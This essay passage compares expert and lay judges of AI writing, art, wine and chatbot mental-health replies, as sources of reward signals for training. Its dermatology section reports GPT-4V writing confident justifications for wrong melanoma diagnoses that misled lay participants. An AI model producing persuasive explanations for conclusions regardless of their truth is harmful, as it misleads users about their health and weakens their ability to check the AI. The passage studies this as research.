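The imitation almost certainly improved, and the prose probably did too, though it may not have improved as much as the experts' votes suggest. Judges can't tell from a 450-word passage whether a plot goes nowhere, and Chakrabarty and colleagues note that raw AI text would need human editing to become a publishable book. An editor could test more directly whether the experts were reacting to signs of AI authorship by removing only harmless giveaways from the prompted passages, such as words that models use unusually often. If the experts then stopped preferring the human versions, their earlier verdicts would have depended more on who they thought wrote the passages than on the quality of the writing.

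### When a blind test is not blind

A judge who recognizes AI prose has in effect seen a label, and labels change ratings. Porter and Machery (2024) report two experiments in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. In the first, people with no expertise in poetry read poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. They identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In the second, which Nature Asia summarizes, 696 people rated the poems on 14 qualities, including beauty and originality. People who were told that a poem came from AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whoever had written it, while people who were told nothing rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

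Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well because they were plainer and easier to understand. Readers expected to like human poems more, so they took their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author. Ease of reading would then be a form of surface appeal, at least for anyone who thinks a difficult poem can be worth the effort. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed with the readers in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024).

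Short stories by newer models have had a similar reception. In a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and another 3% higher if they believed a person had written them. The study had many readers, but three stories of each kind are too few to show much about AI fiction in general. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

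Sears and Weisberg also asked about 900 people to guess who had written a text. Familiarity with AI seemed to help, while people who claimed a literary background did worse than others. This fits the findings of Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They had people sort 300 non-fiction articles into human and AI writing. The majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong about only one article, although none of the five had special training in the task. They relied partly on words that chatbots overuse and partly on subtler qualities such as formality and originality.

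Frequent users are thus a kind of expert that the usual split between trained and untrained judges misses. They may know nothing about how to construct a story, but they have read enough chatbot prose to recognize its patterns. This makes the result for prompted text harder to interpret. An MFA student may dislike a passage because of what they learned in a writing workshop, or because it resembles other ChatGPT text they have read. Comparing trained writers with people recruited online doesn't separate these two explanations. Writers may also have more reason than most to hold machine authorship against a text, since their livelihoods are at stake.

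Artists also seem somewhat better than other people at spotting AI work. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked 11,000 readers to sort 50 pictures into human art and AI images, and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* He left out AI images with obvious defects such as misshapen hands. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who hated AI art averaged 68%.

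One early tester, a hobbyist digital artist, criticized an AI image of a ruined gateway that Alexander particularly liked. The tester said it was "superficially detailed, but all the details are bad and incoherent". The ornaments didn't resemble anything, even allowing for wear, and the left column had a door-like structure that the right column lacked for no apparent reason. The tester said that human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. These complaints are more informative than a low rating because anyone can check them against the picture. They also describe a fault that a casual viewer could easily miss.

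The test is weaker evidence about which pictures people prefer. Alexander concluded that most people slightly preferred the AI art, because the two pictures that readers most often named as their favourite were AI images, as were six of the top ten. But about half of the pictures were by AI, so chance alone would put about five in the top ten. Alexander reports how well artists spotted AI images but not which pictures they liked, so the test can't show whether experts and lay people differ in taste.

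### How far experts and novices agree about human work

The gap between expert and lay judges is older than AI writing. Psychologists who study creativity often have experts independently rate a set of poems or collages, then average the scores. Experts are expensive, so some researchers have tried using students instead. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested this substitution in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. They used 205 very short science-fiction poems that college students had written in ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems for creativity.

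The students scored the poems higher on average than the poets did (4.47 against 3.09). The two groups also ranked the poems very differently, with a correlation of only 0.22 between their average ratings.

As a group, the students had a stable taste in poems that was only weakly related to the poets' taste. Kaufman and colleagues emphasize that the students were inconsistent, and the average rating of ten students would have had a reliability of only 0.58, compared with about 0.8 for ten poets. But the study averaged over about a hundred students, and that average had a reliability of 0.94, so inconsistency can't explain the low correlation. Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.24.

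Experts and novices agreed much more closely on student short stories, with a correlation of 0.71, although the novices were again less consistent. This is perhaps because most people have read many stories but few three-line poems. Film ratings fit this explanation. Professional critics' scores correlated at 0.72 with those of Internet Movie Database users, many of them keen filmgoers, but at only 0.43 with those of college students. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed the research on creativity ratings and concluded that novices may be poor judges, while "quasi-experts" with some experience may be a reasonable compromise. A developer who can't afford to hire poets might therefore do better with keen readers of poetry than with the general public.

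These correlations don't show that the novices were wrong, because the method assumes the experts are right about what is creative and counts any disagreement with them as error. Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, tried to get an independent standard by using where each of 90 poems had been published. The best set of non-expert ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with this standard, and the AI judge Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87. But an editor chose the poems for each publication, so the standard is another expert opinion. Unless the model had already seen the better-known poems in training, the result is good evidence that an AI judge can reproduce the preferences of literary editors, but it doesn't show that the editors were right.

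### Whose judgment should count

The philosopher David Hume took up this problem in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). If beauty is a matter of feeling, it seems nobody's feeling can be mistaken, yet hardly anyone believes all poets are equally good. Hume appealed to "true judges", critics with good sense and fine perception who have practised judging an art, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. He took the verdict these critics agree on as the standard of taste.

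Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good except for a hint of leather, and the other notices a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap, which shows that both men had tasted something real. No similar test can confirm a judgment about a poem, so Hume relied instead on principles drawn from works that have pleased people in many countries and centuries, as Homer's have. That record helps in judging Homer, but a passage that GPT-4o wrote last year doesn't have one.

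The MFA writers meet some of Hume's conditions for good judges, since they have practised and have compared many works. The blind format was meant to prevent prejudice, but it could do so only when they didn't recognize the AI's work. Hume also accepted that good judges can differ without either being wrong. A reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some of the disagreement between writing students and online readers could be harmless in this way.

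John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). The better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. On this view, expert judges deserve more weight because they know the appeal of both smooth, easy prose and stranger, more demanding prose, while many lay judges know only the first. The test doesn't always favour human writers, since the same experts preferred the fine-tuned AI passages. Also, the people who know chatbot prose best are heavy chatbot users, who may have no literary training.

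A common objection to Mill's test is that no preference can count against it. If someone who knows both pleasures prefers the easier one, a defender can always reply that they never properly appreciated the harder one. Mill himself thought that people lose the capacity for higher pleasures when they have no time or opportunity to use it. Still, researchers can run a version of the test by giving lay judges more experience and seeing whether their preferences move toward the experts', as experiments on repeated exposure to paintings have tried to do.

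In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu drew on surveys of more than 1,200 people in 1960s France to argue that taste is largely a product of upbringing and education and serves to mark social class. Teachers and artists tended to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, for example, while manual workers preferred *The Blue Danube*. If this is right, replacing lay judges with MFA writers would train a chatbot to please people with a particular education. Expert standards also change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's account of how American writing programs taught "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and then turned to "Find your voice". A writer trained in 1950 might have marked the same passages differently. Some of the experts also came to doubt their own standards. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they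 had preferred AI text, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

Bourdieu's account explains where expert taste comes from, but not whether it picks up on anything real. A man who learned about wine because his family was rich may still be right that a wine tastes of iron. Kaufman and colleagues also cite several studies in which experts from different cultures agreed about works of art, which the conventions of a single school can't easily explain. The experts' complaints about particular details are hard to dismiss as snobbery, because the ruined gateway does have mismatched columns, whatever the social class of the person who points them out. Neither Hume nor Bourdieu can tell a developer how much that should matter to someone who just likes the picture.

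### Taste as a training signal

A reward model trained on the lay verdicts about quality would score the typical prompted AI passage about 0.3 points above a trained writer's. One trained on the expert verdicts would score the human passage about 1 point higher than the AI passage. The lay-trained model would reward a chatbot for writing much as GPT-4o already did, clichés included, while the expert-trained model would push it away from that style. For the fine-tuned passages, both reward models would favour the AI, by about 0.8 and 0.3 points. A developer who watched only for opposite verdicts would see no cause for concern, even if the fine-tuned passages had faults that neither group of judges could see.

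Recognition is a less likely explanation for the 12-point gap on quality that remained after fine-tuning. Detection software could hardly tell those passages from human writing, and the experts preferred them overall. Unless the experts sensed something the software missed, they were responding to the writing itself when they favored it less than lay judges did. A useful follow-up would ask the experts to mark the lines that bothered them, then show those lines to the lay judges. If lay judges changed their votes once they saw the problem, that would be evidence of an oversight failure, though some might only be deferring to an expert. If they saw it and still didn't mind, the gap would look more like a difference in taste.

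When experts and lay readers differ in taste, the right judges depend on what the writing is for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a funny birthday poem for their aunt wants the aunt to laugh, and a panel of published poets may be worse at predicting that than a hundred college students. A novelist who asks the same chatbot which of two openings is stronger wants the judgment of someone who has read many openings. In both cases, a single reward model trained on pooled votes would favor the taste of whichever group cast more of them. Lay judges cast about 87% of the votes in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

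## Wine tastings and clinical panels as tests of the experts

Hume's two wine tasters were proved right when someone found the key in the barrel. Most experts never get that kind of proof, and their disagreement with lay judges counts against the lay judges only if the experts are measuring something real. If a dermatologist preferred answer B on Monday and answer A on Thursday, their disagreement with lay judges would not be evidence of which answer was better. Wine is a good case for studying this problem because researchers have tested wine experts unusually hard, serving them unlabelled glasses and repeating the same wine several times.

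### Six thousand blind ratings

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 American tastings, in which 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its color. Tasters rated each wine "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great", which the researchers coded as 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had wine training, such as a sommelier course.

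The researchers then fitted an equation that lets price have a different effect on trained and untrained tasters:

$$\text{rating} = 2.337 - 0.048\,\ln P - 0.448\,T + 0.138\,T\ln P$$

Here $P$ is the price in dollars, and $T$ is 1 for a trained taster and 0 for anyone else. Because price enters as a logarithm, going from $5 to $10 has the same effect as going from $50 to $100. For untrained tasters only the first two terms apply, so the coefficient on price is −0.048. For trained tasters it is −0.048 + 0.138, or 0.090.

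A tenfold increase in price raises $\ln P$ by about 2.3, so the equation predicts that untrained tasters will rate the more expensive wine 0.11 lower on the four-point scale and trained tasters will rate it 0.21 higher. On a 100-point scale like those in wine magazines, these differences are four and seven points. The two groups' predicted ratings are equal at $25.70, and below that price trained tasters are predicted to give lower ratings than untrained tasters.

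The evidence for a difference between the groups is fairly strong (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker (p = 0.095). An earlier working paper described their relationship with price as positive, while the journal version described it only as "non-negative". The equation also explains only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so price is almost useless for predicting what one person will think of one glass. Most of the wines were cheap, and when the researchers dropped the most and least expensive tenths, the rest cost between $6 and $15. Within that range, the two groups' ratings moved in opposite directions even more steeply as price rose. This supports the difference between the groups, but the study provides little evidence about $100 bottles.

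### Why price is not an answer key

Trained tasters' higher ratings for expensive wines don't show that they judge quality better than untrained tasters, because scarcity, reputation and experts' opinions also raise prices. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's scores raised the price of Bordeaux, so a sommelier whose ratings follow price may partly be agreeing with Parker.

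Wine prices don't consistently support expert scores over ordinary drinkers' ratings. Bazen, Cardebat and Dubois (2022), in *From Gurus to Geeks?*, found that the average ratings of ordinary drinkers had a larger effect on the price of French red wines than expert scores did. If price were the standard, ordinary drinkers would be the better judges. But price may also affect ratings. According to *Factors influencing wine ratings in an online wine community* (2024), a common explanation for the link between the two is that drinkers take a high price as a sign of quality and rate the wine accordingly.

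A better test is whether tasters can tell two wines apart at all, because the person pouring knows the answer. Goldstein and colleagues describe two such experiments by Weil, who gave tasters three glasses, two with the same wine, and asked them to pick the different one. One experiment paired a good vintage with a bad one, as judged by Parker, and the other paired a producer's reserve wine with its regular one. Tasters chose correctly 41% and 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Those who chose correctly were about as likely to prefer the less highly regarded wine as the more highly regarded one.

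That last result is weaker than it looks. If people either taste the difference or guess, a 41% success rate means that only about 12% tasted it. Nearly three quarters of the correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and the preferences of lucky guessers are uninformative. The experiments show that many drinkers can't detect a difference that the market values highly, but they can't show what the few who detected it preferred.

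### The same wine, three times

In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested the consistency of expert judges over four years, with between 65 and 70 judges each year, in panels of four. Each panel received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from one bottle. The judges didn't know about the repeats. A perfectly consistent judge would have given all three samples the same score.

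About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which suggests they can recognize a bad wine more reliably than they can rank good ones.

In *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, Gawell and Godden (2008) report more favourable results. Over 15 years they tested 571 people taking an advanced tasting course in Australia, three quarters of them winemakers, by hiding duplicate wines in large flights. Two thirds of the tasters showed statistically significant reliability with red wines, and half did with whites. The study also checked that tasters gave different wines different scores. Hodgson's test lacked this check, so a judge who awarded every wine a silver medal would have passed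 it perfectly.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because significant reliability only means that a judge did better than chance. Hodgson proposed a stricter standard in a follow-up, *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009). It requires a score of 0.7 on weighted kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance. Fewer than 30% of the judges in either study would meet it.

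Combining the scores of three tasters made judgments of red wine more consistent, though the improvement was less clear for whites. Gawell and Godden suspect that tasters did better with reds partly because they could use depth of color as a clue to quality. Color is a reasonable clue because it tends to go with flavor, but a panel that relied on it would give very consistent scores and could still overrate a dark, dull wine.

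### Price tags and pleasure

A visible price can change how a wine tastes. Plassmann and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 20 volunteers as they tasted three Cabernet Sauvignons, which they were led to believe were five different wines. According to NEJM, one wine was priced at $5 on some occasions and $45 on others, and another at $10 or $90. The volunteers rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost more, and activity also rose in their medial orbitofrontal cortex. Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* explains that researchers think this part of the brain encodes how pleasant an experience is.

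*How context alters value* repeated the experiment and added a blind tasting for comparison. Wines received an average rating of 5.03 when people didn't know the price, 4.19 with a €3 label and 5.21 with an €18 label. The price effect therefore came mostly from the €3 label, which lowered ratings much more than the €18 label raised them.

The original experiment shows why a rating given with the label in view is poor evidence about the wine itself. Its volunteers were fairly inexperienced drinkers, so it doesn't measure how much a price tag influences a sommelier.

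Jeffrey Postman's letter *Blind Tasting* (2010) argues that if people enjoy a wine more when they believe it is expensive, their extra enjoyment is real, and a blind tasting measures something nobody experiences at dinner. It adds that tannin dulls the palate over a long series of wines, that wines warm up in the glass, and that tasters worry about looking foolish. On this view, Hodgson's results show that competitions are a bad way to judge wine, but tell us less about whether the judges have any skill.

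This is a reasonable defence of enjoying an expensive bottle, but it doesn't help much with medical advice. A reader with ringworm may truly find a warm, confident answer about eczema more satisfying, but the diagnosis is still wrong. The argument is also an awkward defence of expert scores, because a competition exists to compare the wines themselves. If judges need the label to tell the wines apart, their medals add little information beyond what the label already provides.

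### Crowds, critics and the weather

Critics cannot influence the weather, so it provides an independent standard for testing their scores. In Bordeaux, warm growing seasons generally ripen the grapes well, while rain in August can rot them. *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality* (Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores that six critics and two publications gave 371 red Bordeaux wines from the 2004 to 2016 harvests with ratings of the same wines on Vivino, an app on which ordinary drinkers review wine. The study then related both sets of ratings to records from a local weather station.

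The average Vivino rating correlated at about 0.40 with a typical critic's scores. The published correlations for every pair of critics average about 0.57, so the critics agreed with one another more than with the crowd. Both groups responded similarly to the weather. The table gives rating changes at around average temperatures, measured in standard deviations of each group's ratings.

| Change in the weather | Vivino | Critics |
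|---|---|---|
| Growing season 1°C warmer | +0.63 | +0.83 |
| September 1°C warmer | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| 10 mm more rain in August | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| 10 mm more rain from October to March | +0.01 | +0.03 |

The weather and a time trend explained 63% of the variation in the critics' scores for a given château, against 40% for the crowd's. The critics' higher figure may not reflect better tasting, because they know what the summer was like when they taste the new vintage from the barrel a few months after the harvest. A critic could give high scores to a famous warm year without tasting anything unusual. The study also covers only 13 harvests, which is few for an equation with six weather and time variables.

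The gap arose partly because the two groups were judging different things. Drinkers rated a vintage higher the longer they had waited to open it, because young Bordeaux is often harsh, while the critics were predicting how the wine would turn out. The critics seem to have allowed for ageing, since their later scores for the same wines barely differed on average from their first ones, according to an analysis cited by Kopsacheilis and colleagues. They suggest that people buying wine as an investment should listen to the critics, while someone going to a dinner party that night may do better with Vivino.

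Some wine expertise holds up in these tests. Trained tasters differ from other people as a group, many can repeat their judgments better than chance, and critics broadly agree about Bordeaux. Experts may also have keener senses. South China Morning Post's *Wine tasting* reports that John Hayes of Pennsylvania State University found 110 wine experts significantly more sensitive to taste than 220 consumers. But a person who is very sensitive to bitterness can still be inconsistent about which wine deserves a gold medal. A medal from a single judge is weak evidence, and a blind panel's scores are better evidence of what trained people like than of what everyone else should like.

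### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The same questions about consistency apply to experts who rate AI outputs, and the stakes can be much higher. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Kiana Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the responses. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it.

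The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which model had written each response. They scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. The coefficients ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor agreement.

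Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those about self-harm and 0.461 for those about ADHD. The paper's summary ranks suicide and self-harm highest, but its table gives a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real but small, at about 0.14 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

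The low correlations also overstate the problem for training on comparisons, because this version of the statistic counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. The statistic also falls when responses are alike, because the raters then have less to agree about. The strictest psychiatrist's average scores on the two harm scales were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which leaves little room for variation. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but treats these averages as signs of greater harm, so it is unclear whether this psychiatrist thought the responses were nearly harmless or very dangerous.

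### Principle, ignorance or noise

After the psychiatrists rated the responses, the researchers interviewed each of them. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was lenient about the rest. Expert B cared most about whether a response would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Expert C stressed that advice suited to one culture might be wrong in another and gave the lowest scores overall.

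The experts disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C's other 28 scores must have averaged about 3.6 to produce the reported mean of 2.13, which is consistent with only a few responses including the reminder.

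Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled. This is convincing for boundaries, because Expert C described a definite rule and the scores seem to follow it, but the evidence is thinner elsewhere. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so nobody can separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been explaining scores they had already given. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so we can't tell whether they would have repeated their scores. Most of Hodgson's wine judges couldn't repeat their medal decisions, though they could no doubt have explained them.

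Psychiatrists may disagree about suicide because they don't know enough to agree. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, and Expert A made a similar point in the interview. Even experts with the same values might disagree about which response is safer if none of them can tell who is in danger.

Agreement was harder because each psychiatrist saw a single response to a single message, with no patient history and no view of what happened next. Expert B said that raters had to imagine who was receiving the answer, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." If one psychiatrist pictures a lonely teenager and another pictures an adult with a supportive family, they will rate the same sentence differently even if they agree on how to treat each patient. The disagreement may come from different beliefs about what the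 judges cannot see, as in Lang and colleagues' software log example. A longer conversation or a description of the user might remove some of it.

The study is strong evidence that three qualified people can fail to provide a common standard, even with a careful rubric and some practice. It can't show how much they would still fail with thirty psychiatrists and fuller cases. It also had no lay judges, so it can't show whether psychiatrists agree with one another more than other people do.

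### Experts who cannot state their own rules

If experts disagree because they have different principles, asking them to write the principles down should make their judgments easier to predict. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry. The experts scored AI-generated business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness, and later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for scoring some example proposals as they did.

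The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores on new proposals. Without examples, its scores exactly matched the expert's 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Fine-tuning on an expert's scores raised the range to 22% to 46%. They also tried model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters, first using only each expert's background and then adding the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria improved accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another and reduced it for the remaining seven, in one case by 13 percentage points. When the researchers added the experts' reasoning as well, accuracy was higher than with background alone for only one expert.

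Lin and colleagues suggest that much of expert judgment is tacit, so the stated rules capture only part of it. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalizing. Postman describes an older experiment with strawberry jam that suggests giving reasons can even distort a judgment. Students who only tasted five jams rated them much as a group of experts had, but students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that had little to do with the experts'.

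The experiment with business proposals may still reveal more about the model than about the experts. The edited model matched experts' scores for innovativeness only 4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with 20 points or fewer. A model that does this badly is probably using the wrong part of the scale, and a more capable model might make better use of the same criteria. The proposed explanation also fits the results imperfectly, because the researchers list market size among the qualities that often require outside knowledge, yet it was one of the easiest to predict.

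Experts also scored some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and those percentages could come from as few as eight. No score moved by more than one point, so these experts may have been more consistent than the share of unchanged scores suggests.

### What a usable expert standard requires

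Comparing experts with lay judges can still be useful when the experts disagree with each other or with their own earlier ratings. Random inconsistency is the lesser problem because it averages out over many ratings. The individual ratings in Goldstein's tastings were extremely noisy, but 6,000 of them were enough to show that trained and untrained tasters responded differently to the same wines.

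Lasting differences between experts are more serious, because the gap between expert and lay scores depends on whom the developer hires. Expert A gave the 360 mental-health responses an average of 3.8 for boundaries, and Expert C gave them 2.1. If lay judges had given them an average of 3, a developer who had hired only Expert A would have concluded that the lay judges were too harsh, while one who had hired only Expert C would have concluded that they were too lenient.

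A usable panel therefore has to be larger than three. By the standard formula for averages, raising the reliability of the psychiatrists' pooled scores from 0.53 to 0.75 would take about nine similar psychiatrists. For boundaries it would take about 32, and even then the average would hide a dispute about what chatbots ought to do. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating, and grouping the ratings by approach. With several experts for each approach, a developer could check whether those who share an approach give similar scores.

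Many disputes would also shrink if the developer asked narrower questions. Experts A and C would presumably agree on whether a response tells the user it comes from an AI, because that is a matter of fact. Somebody has to set a policy on whether every response should do so, and that choice shouldn't be hidden in an average. For the rash, a developer could ask dermatologists whether an answer names the most likely disease and whether it omits a dangerous possibility, and ask about its tone separately. An expert-lay gap on the first two questions would be much easier to interpret than a gap in overall preference.

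The panel also needs hidden repeats, as in Hodgson's competition, so the developer knows how often each expert contradicts themselves. The experts should not know which model wrote an answer, and they should all have the same description of the person asking. The developer needs to recheck reliability for each new model, because agreement about one chatbot may not extend to another. GPT-5's responses produced the most disagreement about boundaries, while Grok-4's produced the most about empathy.

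A panel that met all these conditions could still be consistently wrong, like tasters who trust the color of a red wine. The experts also need a track record on cases where someone later found out the truth. Dermatologists can build one because a laboratory can examine the skin scraping after they give their opinion.

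## Medical explanations, where a diagnosis can settle who was right

A biopsy can show whether a mole is a melanoma, no matter how convincing anyone found the explanation for the diagnosis. Researchers who study skin disease can therefore check diagnoses without assuming that the experts are right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which compares how people with and without medical training respond to an AI system's explanations. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

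### Twelve photographs and four kinds of help

In the first experiment, 623 lay participants read a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border or several colors, and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half showed melanomas, and light and dark skin were equally represented. Specialists had already verified the diagnoses, for example with a biopsy.

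An image-recognition model also diagnosed each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten of each participant's twelve, which is close to its usual accuracy. Every participant saw the model's diagnosis and confidence at some point, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups that differed in what else they saw. The first group saw nothing more, the second saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, the third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and the fourth saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could interpret images.

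The image model made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V only explained it. GPT-4V was told the diagnosis and instructed to give the reasons for it in short bullet points for a lay reader, whether or not it was correct. In one case the image model had mistaken an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by saying that one half of the mole didn't match the other. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented a feature, but it often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present.

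### Better when the AI was right, worse when it was wrong

Lay participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with help. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
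| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations increased both the gain in the first column and the loss in the second. They made people more likely to follow the AI but no better at telling when they should. An explanation that helped people judge the diagnosis would have increased the gain and reduced the loss.

The evidence is stronger for this overall pattern than for the loss alone. The difference between the two columns was 11.3 points larger with a written explanation than with the bare diagnosis (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6). The extra loss when the AI was wrong could be due to chance (p = 0.11), partly because each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses. The figures seem to come from the half of the participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

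Going along with the AI was not foolish. Someone who had copied its answer every time would have scored 83%, higher than the participants managed. Whether this kind of trust pays off depends on how good the AI is. If people trusted every AI as much as these participants trusted this one, written explanations would raise their accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 61% of the time:

$$13.4\,a = 21.1\,(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.61$$

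Here $a$ is the AI's accuracy. Current chatbots can fall below that level on difficult lesions. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) tested two of them on 200 lesions with biopsy results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each chose the right diagnosis from six options about 42% of the time, and both mistook a melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth. The 61% threshold doesn't carry over exactly, because Lynch's test was harder than a choice between two diagnoses and included only lesions that someone had been worried enough about to remove. But fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses are clearly still a practical problem.

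A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the written explanations, which scored highest. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas, so the main benefit was fewer false alarms. Even when the correct diagnosis is known, someone still has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

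Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness in diagnosis, and their ratings show how lay people reacted to explanations that specialists thought were poor. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read a written explanation improved by 9 to 12 points more than those who saw heat maps or comparison photographs. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay participants found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The dermatologists agreed with one another only moderately, so the division between good and poor explanations is imprecise. Even so, the result looks much like an expert-lay gap caused by surface appeal.

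### How far physicians could fall

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice had a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and the conditions included Lyme disease, eczema and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's suggestions raised this by about 21 percentage points, and when the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed.

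Physicians can check an explanation against what they already know, Xu explains in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department. For someone with less experience, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

This is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Lay participants started at about 70% accuracy, so they had much more room to get worse than physicians, who were right 11.5% of the time and could lose at most 11.5 points. Some physicians may also have followed the AI's errors without any effect on their scores, because switching from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't change accuracy.

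The best evidence that expertise helps comes from comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got none of the cases right where the AI was mistaken. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0), after adjusting for factors such as age and years of experience. It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Because everyone saw the same kind of photographs, task difficulty can't explain these differences. But the measure also counts people who would have been wrong without the AI, so it partly measures ignorance.

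The same problem affects a finding about lay participants. Before they saw the AI's answers, the deferential participants were 65.8% accurate, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but people who are bad at spotting melanomas will also tend to miss the cases that the AI gets wrong, and they then count as deferential under the definition.

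Written explanations helped physicians the least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, though the difference was not statistically significant (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). They did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. Among lay participants, written explanations of wrong diagnoses made confidence match accuracy less closely.

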